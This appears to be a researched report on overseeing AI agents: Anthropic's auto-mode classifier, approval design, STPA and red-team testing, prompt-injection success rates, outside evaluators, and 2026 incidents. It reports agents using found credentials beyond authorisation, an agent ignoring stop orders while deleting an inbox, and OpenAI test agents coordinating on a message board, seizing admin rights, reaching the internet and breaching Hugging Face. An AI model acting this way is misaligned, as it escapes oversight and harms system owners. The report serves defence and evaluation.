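Anthropic responded with auto mode, which replaces most permission requests with an automated check. It became the default for new sessions on individual and team plans in August 2026, and in October Anthropic announced the same change for most of its Claude apps.

Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, run without a check, and so do edits inside the project folder, which the user can review and undo. A second model, called a classifier, checks most other actions before they run and decides whether to allow or block them. A fast first pass flags anything doubtful, and a slower second pass reconsiders only the flagged actions. If the classifier blocks an action, Claude can look for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, a person has to take over.

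The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results that tools return. The agent's explanations therefore can't influence the classifier's decision, and instructions hidden in a web page don't reach it. But the classifier sometimes lacks the information to determine where a detail came from. If the agent asks to cancel a particular job, for instance, the classifier's input may not show whether the agent looked up the job's name or invented it.

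Anthropic published error rates for the first pass alone and for the two passes together:

| Test | First pass only | Both passes |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions wrongly blocked, out of 10,000 real ones | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Harmful "overeager" actions missed, out of 52 real ones | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data-theft attempts missed, out of 1,000 synthetic ones | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second pass removes about 95 per cent of the false alarms but more than doubles the share of harmful actions that get through. In an "overeager" action, the agent tries to help but exceeds what the user authorised, for example by using a credential it happened to find. The test had only 52 cases, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. The cases came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the test leaves out actions that nobody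 noticed.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to the action. For example, a user might ask Claude to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the classifier might count this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic has not found a fix whose benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 13.6 per cent. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This second comparison is weaker because users chose their own mode and may have picked manual approval for riskier work.

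Anthropic also commissioned a prompt injection test from Trajectory Labs, in which none of 720 attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09 per cent of the time with no permission checks, so the test provides little evidence of how much protection auto mode adds.

Anthropic considers auto mode substantially better for people who would otherwise skip permission checks, but arguably worse for those who review every action carefully. The experiment suggests that few people review that carefully. An organisation can't assume its own staff are in either group without testing them.

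### Should people approve every action?

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners tell organisations to prevent agents from taking high-impact actions without a person's approval. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* quotes Anthropic's researchers as arguing that requiring approval for every action "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits".

These positions are largely compatible. The agencies don't ask people to approve every action, and both of Anthropic's articles on auto mode advise careful human review of high-stakes actions, such as changes to critical production systems. The agencies also recommend having a second agent check new tasks against policy before they run, which resembles what auto mode does. An organisation can follow both sets of advice by having people review a short list of high-impact actions and leaving the rest to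 rules and automated checks.

Auto mode and the agencies still differ over what counts as approval. Auto mode can allow a drastic action if the classifier classifies it as something the user has already asked for, whereas the agencies would want a person to agree to that particular action beforehand. The classifier's typical mistake is to interpret a general request too broadly, so this difference affects the actions that the agencies worry about most. Administrators can reduce the risk by listing actions that auto mode must always refuse, which a person then has to carry out or approve some other way.

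### Four hundred requests a day

Suppose a company's agents make 400 requests a day, and one employee spends 30 seconds reviewing each, or 200 minutes in total. If the employee instead reviewed only the 20 irreversible requests, which are the most important, and spent five minutes on each, the work would take 100 minutes. This would halve the total review time and give each of those 20 requests ten times as much.

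The second arrangement catches more harmful requests only if enough of them are among the 20. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the employee catches 20 per cent of harmful requests in 30 seconds and 70 per cent in five minutes. Reviewing the 20 then catches more if they include over 29 per cent of all harmful requests (0.2 ÷ 0.7), even with no check on the other 380. The employee could also use the 100 minutes saved to review 50 of those 380 later, at two minutes each.

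These timings don't include how long a request waits for a reviewer. Agents may make ten of the 20 requests in the same hour, or one at midnight, so the company needs someone on duty and a deputy. If nobody answers a request, it should expire and the agent should not take the action. If software approved requests that went unanswered for an hour, an attacker would only need to wait until the office had closed.

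To choose the 20, the company can go through its map of what each agent is able to do and rate every type of action by its impact, the likelihood that it goes wrong and whether staff can reverse it:

| Type of request | Per day | Impact if wrong | Likelihood of error | Reversible? | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an internal draft | 250 | Low | High | Yes | Run, with spot checks |
| Read permitted company records | 90 | Low unless data leaves the company | Low | Nothing to reverse | Run and log |
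| Update software in a test environment | 40 | Low | Medium | Yes | Automated check |
| Pay a new or changed bank account | 12 | High | Medium | Rarely | Person approves |
| Delete records that have no backup | 5 | High | Low | No | Person approves |
| Send customer data outside the company | 3 | High | Low | No | Person approves |

None of these ratings is enough by itself. Sending a meeting reminder is irreversible but hardly ever matters, and a queue full of reminders would tire the approver. Shutting down a hospital's booking system is reversible, but patients could suffer before anyone restarts it. A low likelihood shouldn't exempt an action from approval if it could ruin the company, especially since the estimate may rest on only a few months of logs. Limits should apply to daily totals as well as single requests.

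The agencies say the agent must not decide which actions need approval, because whatever leads it to request a harmful action can also lead it to rate that action as low-risk. If the fraudster's email has led the agent to treat the new bank account as genuine, the agent will probably class the payment as routine. An agent can usefully request approval for additional actions, but it shouldn't be able to remove any from the list of those that require it.

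The software that runs the tool calls has to enforce the list, because an instruction to the model may not be enough. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to.

### What the approver should see

Showing approvers an agent's steps can make a wrong result look convincing. In their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues gave 12 people three kinds of summary of an agent's finished work. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's steps and the most with a summary based on the task's specification. When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

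The researchers then built an interface that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and tested it on another 12 people. Participants found errors faster than with the original interface, but overall accuracy barely changed, and they were more confident in the agent's answer when they missed an error. With only 12 participants, a moderate gain in accuracy could easily go undetected. Still, a company measuring only review time or staff satisfaction would have judged the new design a success.

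For the £18,400 payment, the approver's screen could show the account in the request beside the account the company last paid, along with the amount, the contract and the email that led to the request. Where possible, these facts should come from the payment and accounting systems, because an approver who relies on the agent's summary may repeat the mistake of the participant who trusted the shopping-cart log.

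Clear wording isn't enough either. Yan's participants approved many unrequested actions even when they saw plain descriptions of the data, recipient or amount involved. Dissanayake and colleagues mention "cognitive forcing" designs, which make people think about a problem before or while they receive AI assistance. For example, an approver might have to look up the supplier's account number before the screen shows the one in the agent's request. This is practical for 20 requests a day but would be tedious for 400.

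Users can also make fewer decisions by approving a plan before work starts. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* describes Plan Mode, in which the user can review, edit and approve everything Claude intends to do. This gives the user more context than a series of separate requests. But when a user approves a plan to process the day's invoices, neither the user nor the agent has seen the fraudster's email yet, so the company still needs to hold the payment until someone has checked it.

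### Second approvers and drills

A second approver helps most when the two people make different mistakes. If each misses 40 per cent of harmful requests and their errors are independent, only 16 per cent get past both. But the second person may take less care because a colleague has already approved the request, and the first because someone else will check it. Gaube and colleagues found such a risk when they applied their framework to a hiring system with two designated overseers, each of whom could leave responsibility to the other. It is better for the second approver to decide without seeing the first decision, and preferably from different evidence. For example, one approver could call the supplier on a number already on file while the other checks the contract.

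Software can provide some of the second opinions. The agencies suggest that several agents approve moderate-risk actions, and that a person also approves high-risk ones. But an organisation shouldn't assume that a person and a model will make independent errors. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode missed 116 of the dangerous commands. The testers caught six of these, but would have caught about 16 if their refusals had been unrelated to auto mode's. Some commands were probably harder for both to recognise.

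Organisations can test their approvers much as they test an automated monitor, by planting harmful-looking requests among the real ones. The experiment used this method. Its main precaution, which workplace tests also need, was to ensure that approving a planted request did not trigger any action. Tests should also include unusual but legitimate requests, because otherwise a reviewer who refuses everything unusual would get a perfect score.

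One drill a week gives a usable estimate within a year. If staff catch 40 out of 50 planted requests, their true catch rate for that kind of request is probably between about 67 and 89 per cent. The measured rate will be too high if staff can recognise a drill, for instance because nobody has heard of the supplier.

It is less clear whether drills make people more careful. In the programming study, the extra vigilance after a visible failure seemed to disappear after a single correct task. The rate at which participants fixed silent errors rose from 28 to 51 per cent in the second round, after they had seen their first results, but practice could also explain the increase. None of these studies followed reviewers through months of ordinary work, so the evidence better supports using drills to measure oversight than to improve it.

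### Authority to stop a system

An approver can refuse one payment, but if six odd requests arrive in ten minutes, someone should stop the agent. The person on duty needs permission to do this without first asking a manager. They also need a control that works outside the agent, because the model might not obey an instruction to stop. The control should block new tool calls, suspend the agent's credentials and apply to its sub-agents, which might otherwise keep working.

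Stopping an agent can also do damage. An agent halted halfway through moving a database may leave records in two places, so designers should provide a safe state for each kind of task, and staff should practise bringing the agent to it. Practice also shows how long a stop takes. If an agent makes 50 payments an hour and staff need 12 minutes to suspend it, ten more payments will go out after they decide to act.

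People will hesitate to use this authority if a false alarm counts against them. The organisation should record the cost of a mistaken stop as an operating cost, not as the employee's failure, and drop targets that reward fast approval. Otherwise, as Gaube and colleagues warn, the overseer may end up as a scapegoat for faults in the system's design. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but a named overseer provides little protection if they fear being penalised for stopping the system.

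## How is a running AI system tested for weaknesses?

Approvers and monitors deal with harmful requests as they arrive. In a security review, testers try to find ways to cause such requests before an attacker does. For example, a retailer might review an agent that answers customers' emails and can issue refunds.

### Permission, map and threat model

The retailer starts by giving the testers written permission. It can allow tests of its own agent, but not of the model provider's servers, the payment company's systems or the courier's tracking site, even though the agent uses all three. The permission should therefore list the systems and accounts the testers may touch, the dates, the methods they may use and the person to phone if something breaks.

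The safest way to test the system is to use a copy with invented customers, a payment program that moves no money and no connection to outside networks, because some tests of agents in 2026 reached real organisations. But a copy can differ from the live system, for instance by lacking a recently granted permission, so testers should compare the two configurations before relying on the results.

The testers then map the system. If the retailer has kept an inventory of its agents and a map of their credentials, most of this work is already done. The testers also record who can write to each source the agent reads. Anyone can send an email, and customers fill in the "reason for return" box, but only warehouse staff can change the returns record.

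A threat model describes who might attack the system, what they want, what they know and what they can reach. The retailer might worry about a customer who wants a refund without returning the goods, or a thief using a stolen customer account. OWASP's list and MITRE's ATLAS are good sources of further examples. The testers need to write down what they assume about the attacker, because one who knows the agent's tools and instructions will probably succeed more often than one who has to guess.

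### Applying STPA to refunds

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding hazards that arise from how parts of a system interact, even when no part is broken. Engineers use it in aviation and for autonomous vehicles, and *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) notes that they recently started applying it to frontier AI.

The analyst first names the losses to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. For the retailer, the loss is money and the hazard is paying a refund it doesn't owe. The analyst then draws the control structure, which shows what each person or program controls and what information it gets back. Here the agent commands the payment program and uses the order and warehouse records to find out what the customer bought and returned.

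The next step is to list unsafe control actions, meaning commands that would lead to a hazard in a particular context. In the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) give four ways in which a command can be unsafe:

| Way of being unsafe | Refund agent | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | Issues no refund although the warehouse has the goods | Refund or refer to staff by a set deadline |
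| Given in the wrong context | Refunds an order that the retailer has already refunded | One refund per item |
| Given too early, too late or out of order | Refunds an item before the warehouse has it | Warehouse record must come first |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | Does not apply, because a refund is a single command | None |

Finally, the analyst works backwards from each unsafe action to the conditions that would allow it. The agent might refund an item too early because it accepts a customer's word that the parcel is on its way, or because the warehouse system is down and the agent assumes the goods have arrived. The handbook also tells analysts to consider whether an adversary could introduce the flaw. A dishonest customer could do so by attaching a courier receipt that is false or contains instructions for the model.

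In all of these cases, the payment program accepts any refund within the agent's limit. It should reject a refund unless the warehouse's own record shows that the item has arrived. This rule would stop an honest mistake and a prompt injection equally well, because it doesn't depend on what the model has read.

Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, also want software independent of the agent to enforce such rules. They sort actions into those it always blocks, those it requires, those it allows without asking and those a user must confirm. The retailer could block refunds without a warehouse record, require a message to the customer after each refund, allow small refunds for returned goods and ask a person about lost parcels.

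Doshi and colleagues give the example of a calendar agent that moves a meeting and, in the email to colleagues, discloses the medical appointment that caused the clash. They described this agent in Alloy, a language for checking designs, whose software searches every sequence of steps up to a set length. The software quickly found leaks when there were no rules and found none once the rules were in place. This tested only the design, and they have not yet built the program that would enforce the rules on a working agent. The guarantee also depends on accurate records, so if warehouse staff scan in an empty box as a return, the refund still goes out.

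STPA takes a lot of work. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) estimates that a small system with 20 control actions can produce 80 unsafe actions and 320 scenarios. A language model can do some of the drafting. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) found models effective at working through a similar checklist, though people still had to review the output. An analyst with little time could start with the irreversible actions. STPA also considers only the worst case, so it doesn't estimate how often an attack would work.

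### Code review, simulated attacks and verification

Before attacking the system, the testers read its code and settings. They check whether the payment program enforces the refund limit or the limit appears only in the model's instructions, whether access keys have been left in configuration files, and whether the system verifies its updates. This review would have revealed several of the ordinary software flaws described earlier, and it takes less work than finding them by attack.

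The testers then carry out simulated attacks, often called red teaming. They put hostile material where an outsider could put it, give the agent a normal task and see what happens. They should decide beforehand what counts as success, and judge the result by the payment program's records rather than the agent's report.

When an attack works, a colleague who wasn't involved has to verify it by repeating it from the written notes on a clean copy of the system and checking that the fault isn't in the test. The testers should stop at the least harmful proof, since a £1 refund to a test account demonstrates the weakness as well as a £5,000 one.

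An attack that works only some of the time still reveals a vulnerability. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) reran successful attacks from a public competition and found that many did not work reliably even against the same model. A tester who tries a reported attack once and dismisses it when it fails may therefore be discarding a real finding.

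The retailer needs to repeat the tests whenever the model, a tool or a privilege changes. When Dziemian and colleagues ran a stored set of attacks against two generations of Google's model, the attacks succeeded 45 per cent of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16 per cent against Gemini 3 Pro. A retailer that switched models to save money could end up with a more vulnerable one without noticing. A change of setting can matter too. The same attacks succeeded against the Kimi K2 model 30 per cent of the time when it wrote out its reasoning and 35 per cent when it did not. A new tool or privilege may make each successful attack more harmful even if the success rate stays the same, so the analyst should also redo the relevant part of the STPA.

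### Why one success rate misleads

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. A low rate can still leave a system exposed, because an attacker who can send one email can usually send 50. If each attempt independently has a 2 per cent chance of success, the probability that at least one of the 50 succeeds is 64 per cent (1 minus 0.98 to the power of 50).

If 300 test attacks all fail, the true success rate could still be about 1 per cent. At that rate, 300 independent attacks would all fail about 5 per cent of the time, so the result rules out only rates above about 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. (Dividing three by the number of tests gives a quick approximation of this limit.) An attacker facing a 1 per cent rate has a 39 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts. If a team repairs a fault and then repeats the attack only 20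 times without success, it can't rule out a rate of 13 per cent at the same confidence level.

Attempts are rarely independent, though, and the calculation can be wrong in either direction. Suppose an attack works 4 per cent of the time on half of an agent's tasks and never on the rest. The average is 2 per cent, but the chance that at least one of 50 attempts on a randomly chosen task succeeds is only 43 per cent, because the attack never works on half the tasks. Something similar seems to have happened in tests by the security company Gray Swan. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on that model succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63 per cent with 100. Independent attempts would have given about 38 per cent with ten and 99 per cent with 100.

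Adaptive attackers see why an attempt failed and change the next one, so their chances of success rise as they go. The failure of 300 old attacks is very little evidence that a system will withstand them, because their next attempt may be of a kind that nobody tested.

### The US institute's hijacking tests

The clearest measurement of this effect comes from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first released in January 2025, describes CAISI's tests of an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. CAISI used AgentDojo, an open-source test framework that simulates office work, travel booking, Slack and banking. In each test, the agent had a legitimate task and came across material meant to divert it to a harmful one.

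The strongest existing attack succeeded 11 per cent of the time. Testers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then used some of the office tasks to develop new attacks for this model, and tried them on office tasks they had held back. The best new attack succeeded 81 per cent of the time, so testing with existing attacks alone would have badly underestimated the model's vulnerability. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, so an attacker may not need to know much about the system.

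CAISI also looked separately at five harmful tasks, ranging from emailing a stranger a harmless message to stealing a user's largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57 per cent, but the tasks differed in both success rate and severity. Running a malicious script often succeeded and was serious, while stealing files succeeded less often but would do far more damage than a stray email. When the testers tried each attack 25 times, the average rose to 80 per cent. If the attempts had been independent and equally likely to succeed, it would have been very close to 100 per cent, so some tasks must have been much harder to carry out than others.

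Claude 3.5 Sonnet is long out of date, and these percentages don't apply to current models. But any test that uses only known attacks can still have the same fault.

### Two public competitions

Competitions bring in far more attackers than an institute can employ. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a competition that Gray Swan ran in March and April 2025, sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes, making about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 simulated scenarios. They got the agents to break their rules more than 62,000 times, and every model failed at least once on every type of harmful behaviour.

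Indirect attacks, placed in material such as documents and log entries, succeeded 27.1 per cent of the time, compared with 5.7 per cent for direct attacks made in conversation. The organisers then selected 4,700 of the best attacks and tried them on 19 models, including some that had not been in the competition. With one attempt, models broke the rules on 20 to 60 per cent of the behaviours, and with ten attempts most models came close to 100 per cent. Each of these attacks had already worked on at least one model, so the figures describe an attacker who already has a good collection of attacks.

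The competition in Dziemian and colleagues' paper took place later in 2025 and tested only indirect injection. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and, in nearly all scenarios, leave no sign of it in the agent's final answer. Success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

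The results look very different depending on what is counted. The 8,648 successful attacks made up 3.2 per cent of all attempts but 12.8 per cent of the 67,634 attempts that participants chose to submit for judging. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in only 0.5 per cent of attempts, but those successes covered 13 of the 37 harmful behaviours in the main results. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16 per cent of attempts, nearly twice its official rate. The official rate leaves out cases where the model's answer revealed the attack, although a company would still count a file stolen in such a case as a loss.

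Dziemian and colleagues regard their success rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is to an attacker who gets a single turn, because participants could see the whole conversation and knew which action to cause, while real attackers usually have to guess. But the rates also include clumsy first tries that a practised criminal would not send. The 44 stored attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44 to 81 per cent of the time against the other models. A buyer can reasonably use the results to compare models, but not to predict how often their own agent will fail.

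### Results for models released in 2026

Attacks succeed much less often against newer models. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Claude Opus 5 worked in 129 browser scenarios, citing the system card in which Anthropic published its test results. In a Gray Swan test, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0 per cent of the time against Opus 5 and 5.5 per cent against Claude Opus 4.8. With one attempt, the rates were 0.2 and 0.5 per cent, according to TechFeed.

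| Test | Target | Attackers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, office tasks | Government testers | 11% with known attacks, 81% with tailored ones |
| *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* | 22 models, 44 scenarios | Almost 2,000 people | Over 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts |
| Dziemian and colleagues | 13 models, 41 scenarios | 464 people | 0.5% to 8.5%, depending on the model |
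| Opus 5 system card | Claude Opus 5, 28 scenarios | 1,130 stored attacks | 0.2% at one attempt, 2.0% at 15 |

The improvement is probably real, but the last line of the table comes from the least demanding test, because its attacks were fixed in advance. Gray Swan also gives AI companies the attacks that contestants found against their models, so that the companies can improve them. A model trained on those attacks may resist similar ones better than new ones. TechFeed says this test replaced the one from the 2025 competition because Claude models had nearly reached the best possible score on the older test. The browser result could not rule out failures in 2.3 per cent of real situations, even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of them.

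A model's attack success rate also differs from that of a product built on it. Anthropic tested its browser agent with an automated, adaptive attacker that had 100 attempts in each environment. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 8.0 per cent of the time without safeguards, 7.6 per cent with the original safeguards and 1.4 per cent with improved ones. A retailer that uses the same model without those safeguards should expect a rate closer to 8 per cent.

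Developers are hard to compare because they publish different amounts of test data. In June 2026 VentureBeat found that Anthropic published injection results for four kinds of use, several of them with repeated attempts. OpenAI published a single score for one kind, against known attacks, and Google published none for injection. A developer that publishes a failure rate may therefore look worse than one that publishes nothing. Outside tests, such as the now regular Gray Swan competition, help with comparison. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes six rounds of the competition between late 2025 and August 2026, as well as a three-week public contest against agents as companies deploy them.

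### Who does the testing

In-house testers know the system, can read all of its code and can test every new version. They also tend to share the designers' assumptions, and their manager may be waiting to release the product. Testers hired from outside bring fresh ideas but have limited time. The company chooses them and usually decides what they may publish.

METR evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September 2026 under conditions typical of outside evaluations. It had access to the model for ten business days under an unpaid agreement. METR drafted the summary, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final text. METR was studying the model's effect on AI research, not looking for vulnerabilities, but a security tester could easily face the same limits.

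A bug bounty pays outsiders only for the valid vulnerabilities they report, and it attracts people with unusual skills. But a month without reports may mean that the system is secure, that the rewards are too small or that nobody looked, and the organisation can't tell which. Independent researchers choose their own targets and can publish what they find, which makes them valuable for testing areas a company would rather not examine. However, they work from outside, without access to the logs, and may not have permission to test the system.

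Independent tests can fill gaps in the developers' own reports. VentureBeat cites one by the company Promptfoo, in which attempts to get round the rules of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 succeeded 4.3 per cent of the time at first and 78.5 per cent over longer conversations. OpenAI's system card had no equivalent figure. (Promptfoo was testing whether users could talk the model into breaking its rules, which is a different problem from indirect injection.)

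### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place outside evaluators inside the company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI soon endorsed the idea. These evaluators could follow a model's development and talk to staff, which a tester with ten days of access can't do.

By 15 October, six employees of METR, an outside evaluator, had Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They have no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may question these redactions publicly without revealing what they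 conceal.

Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic plans three levels of access, and evaluators at the lowest level, currently including the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, need the company's approval to publish. Reuters had reported days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets.

Evaluators may also lack independence from the companies they assess. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work, which is led by Faculty, Accenture's AI business. Anthropic and Accenture already had a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture's work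 is the part closest to a security review, since Reuters says it will include adversarial testing.

The group is also small. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Krell's company works in the same field, so he may have a commercial interest, but his point holds if six people are to follow tens of thousands of agents. They could still examine a few important questions well.

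Early results from outside access are mixed. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An evaluator that depended entirely on Anthropic's goodwill might not have published that. But on the same day METR published the assessment, discussed earlier, from which Anthropic had removed most of the key evidence. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, argued in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details would speed up other companies and so increase the risks that worry METR. He also said that this work began well before the September pledge and is separate from it. Both of METR's November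 reports concern the speed of AI research, so an Anthropic customer can learn nothing from them about exploitable weaknesses.

OpenAI was further behind in October. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that the company was "actively finalizing contracts" with outside assessors and promised details within weeks. It had just dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Embedded evaluators depend on staff who are willing to talk to them, and a public dispute like this will make some employees more cautious, whoever is right.

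### Hacktron's route into OpenAI

In September 2026 Hacktron, a small Indian security company, said it had used Claude to get into OpenAI's systems. The main claim holds up because, according to InfoCity's *Системы OpenAI были взломаны при помощи ИИ-моделей Anthropic* (2026), OpenAI thanked the researchers and confirmed that it had fixed the vulnerabilities. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* also covered the case. The finer details come mostly from Hacktron.

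Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools, gaining access to employee accounts* dates the intrusion to 25 July. The researchers started from an outdated component in OpenAI's public discussion forum, then used a flaw in the company's shared login system to take over employees' ChatGPT and Codex accounts. Those accounts were connected to OpenAI's private code. To prove this, the team proposed a harmless change to the code, then stopped and reported the problem. OpenAI fixed it within 14 hours and paid $6,500.

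People found the outdated component, Claude Opus 5 wrote the code to exploit it after Opus 4.8 had failed to, and people did the rest by hand. Claude therefore did less than some headlines suggest. The version of Claude they used had fewer restrictions, and Anthropic provides it to authorised security researchers.

The intrusion began with weaknesses in ordinary software, but connected AI accounts then gave the intruders a path to the code. A credential map that covered only the forum's own server would have missed that path. The case also shows that the scope of a test can be too narrow. InfoCity reports that the forum was formally outside OpenAI's bounty programme, so the reward covered only the login flaw. Testers who kept to the programme's scope would never have started at the forum, though an attacker could. Organisations should include in the scope any system that shares a login with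 an important one, or get permission from its owner and test it separately.

### AI-assisted search and false reports

Hacktron spent less than $3,000 on the model and put in a few hours of work over less than three days, according to InfoCity. Turning a known flaw into a working attack used to require rare skills, which protected many organisations that were slow to update their software. If a model can do this cheaply, those organisations have less time to update. Opus 5 also succeeded where Opus 4.8 failed, which means a system can become easier to attack without anyone changing it. A new generation of models is therefore a reason to repeat old tests.

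Models can search for vulnerabilities at a scale that people can't. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic has disclosed more than 500 previously unknown vulnerabilities that its model found. People still contribute a lot, at least on hard problems. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026), a team of people working with AI got much further on the most realistic challenge than any team made up only of AI agents. The agents had trouble with their environment, partly because they lacked administrator privileges, so the comparison doesn't show how well they would have done with better tools.

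A count of real discoveries leaves out the false reports, which someone also has to check. Suppose a small software project receives 200 reports a week that people have produced with AI, of which 10 describe real vulnerabilities. If each takes 45 minutes to check, the project needs 150 hours a week, or nearly four full-time employees, though a sender may have spent only a minute on each report. A false report may cite the right files and describe a plausible attack, so the maintainer can't dismiss it at a glance. The false reports delay the real ones, and the project may stop reading any of them.

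The best remedy is to make the sender prove the claim. *AIRTBench* (2025), a set of 70 security challenges for AI models, does this by hiding a secret code in each challenge that a model can obtain only by solving it. A program then checks the answer. A software project could similarly require each report to include a test that triggers the fault on a clean copy of the software, and run that test automatically in isolation. If this removed 95 per cent of the 190 false reports and lost one of the 10 real ones, about 19 reports would remain, which would take 14 hours to check.

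This works less well for prompt injection, where a real attack may succeed only one time in 20 and so fail the automatic check. The project would have to run each test many times and accept a lower success rate as proof. Even then, a test can only confirm that the fault exists, and a maintainer still has to decide whether an attacker could reach it and what they could gain.

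## What did the incidents of 2026 show?

In 2026, AI agents entered computer systems without authorisation, mostly while developers were training or testing the agents. Several of the organisations involved have published dated accounts, from which readers can calculate the detection lag (the time between an event and its discovery by the organisation responsible for the system) and learn how that organisation responded.

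### Weeks of warnings at OpenAI

The best-documented case began in OpenAI's research environment with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. Each agent worked on its own isolated computer. The agents had no direct internet access and were not permitted to contact each other, but they could install software from a shared package server. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that stop its public models from helping with cyber attacks, to measure the models' full ability.

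Agents had been misusing the package server long before the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, an agent in a training run left a request for help there on 12 May, and other agents then began using the server as a message board. On 26 May agents used the server to reach the internet. Around that time an internal team saw an agent using the board and noticed forbidden internet access, but the work continued.

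On 26 June agents gained administrator rights on the server. A security monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found the message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. Late on 4 July the agents' heavy use made the server unavailable. This time responders discovered that agents had administrator rights, took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and just after midnight on 8 July (UTC) agents were on the internet again.

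Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed and failed to act on several warnings. In June, the alert came within about a day and reached people who understood where the activity came from, so the main failure was not acting on it. They may have thought it normal for agents in a hacking test to behave like hackers. A written list of the machines each test was allowed to attack would have helped, because a sweep of the company's own network would then have clearly broken the rules.

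The repair in early July addressed the server but not the agents' behaviour. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or realise how much the agents' communication mattered. Some of the agents in the July tests ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while the board was in use. OpenAI later found that this kind of probing had increased during one of the model's training runs, and that training had sometimes rewarded it. Slow detection is therefore especially harmful during training, because unnoticed behaviour can become more common in the finished model.

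### The attack on Hugging Face

Agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July. They exploited vulnerabilities in the company's software and used login details that its users had left exposed online. In under 13 hours they went from running code on one machine to having administrator-level access to several groups of servers. By 13 July they had run code on 41 of the company's dataset servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

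METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 agents were on the message board. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face contained the attack, reported it to law enforcement and disclosed it publicly on 16 July. It knew that an autonomous agent was responsible but not whose agent it was. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

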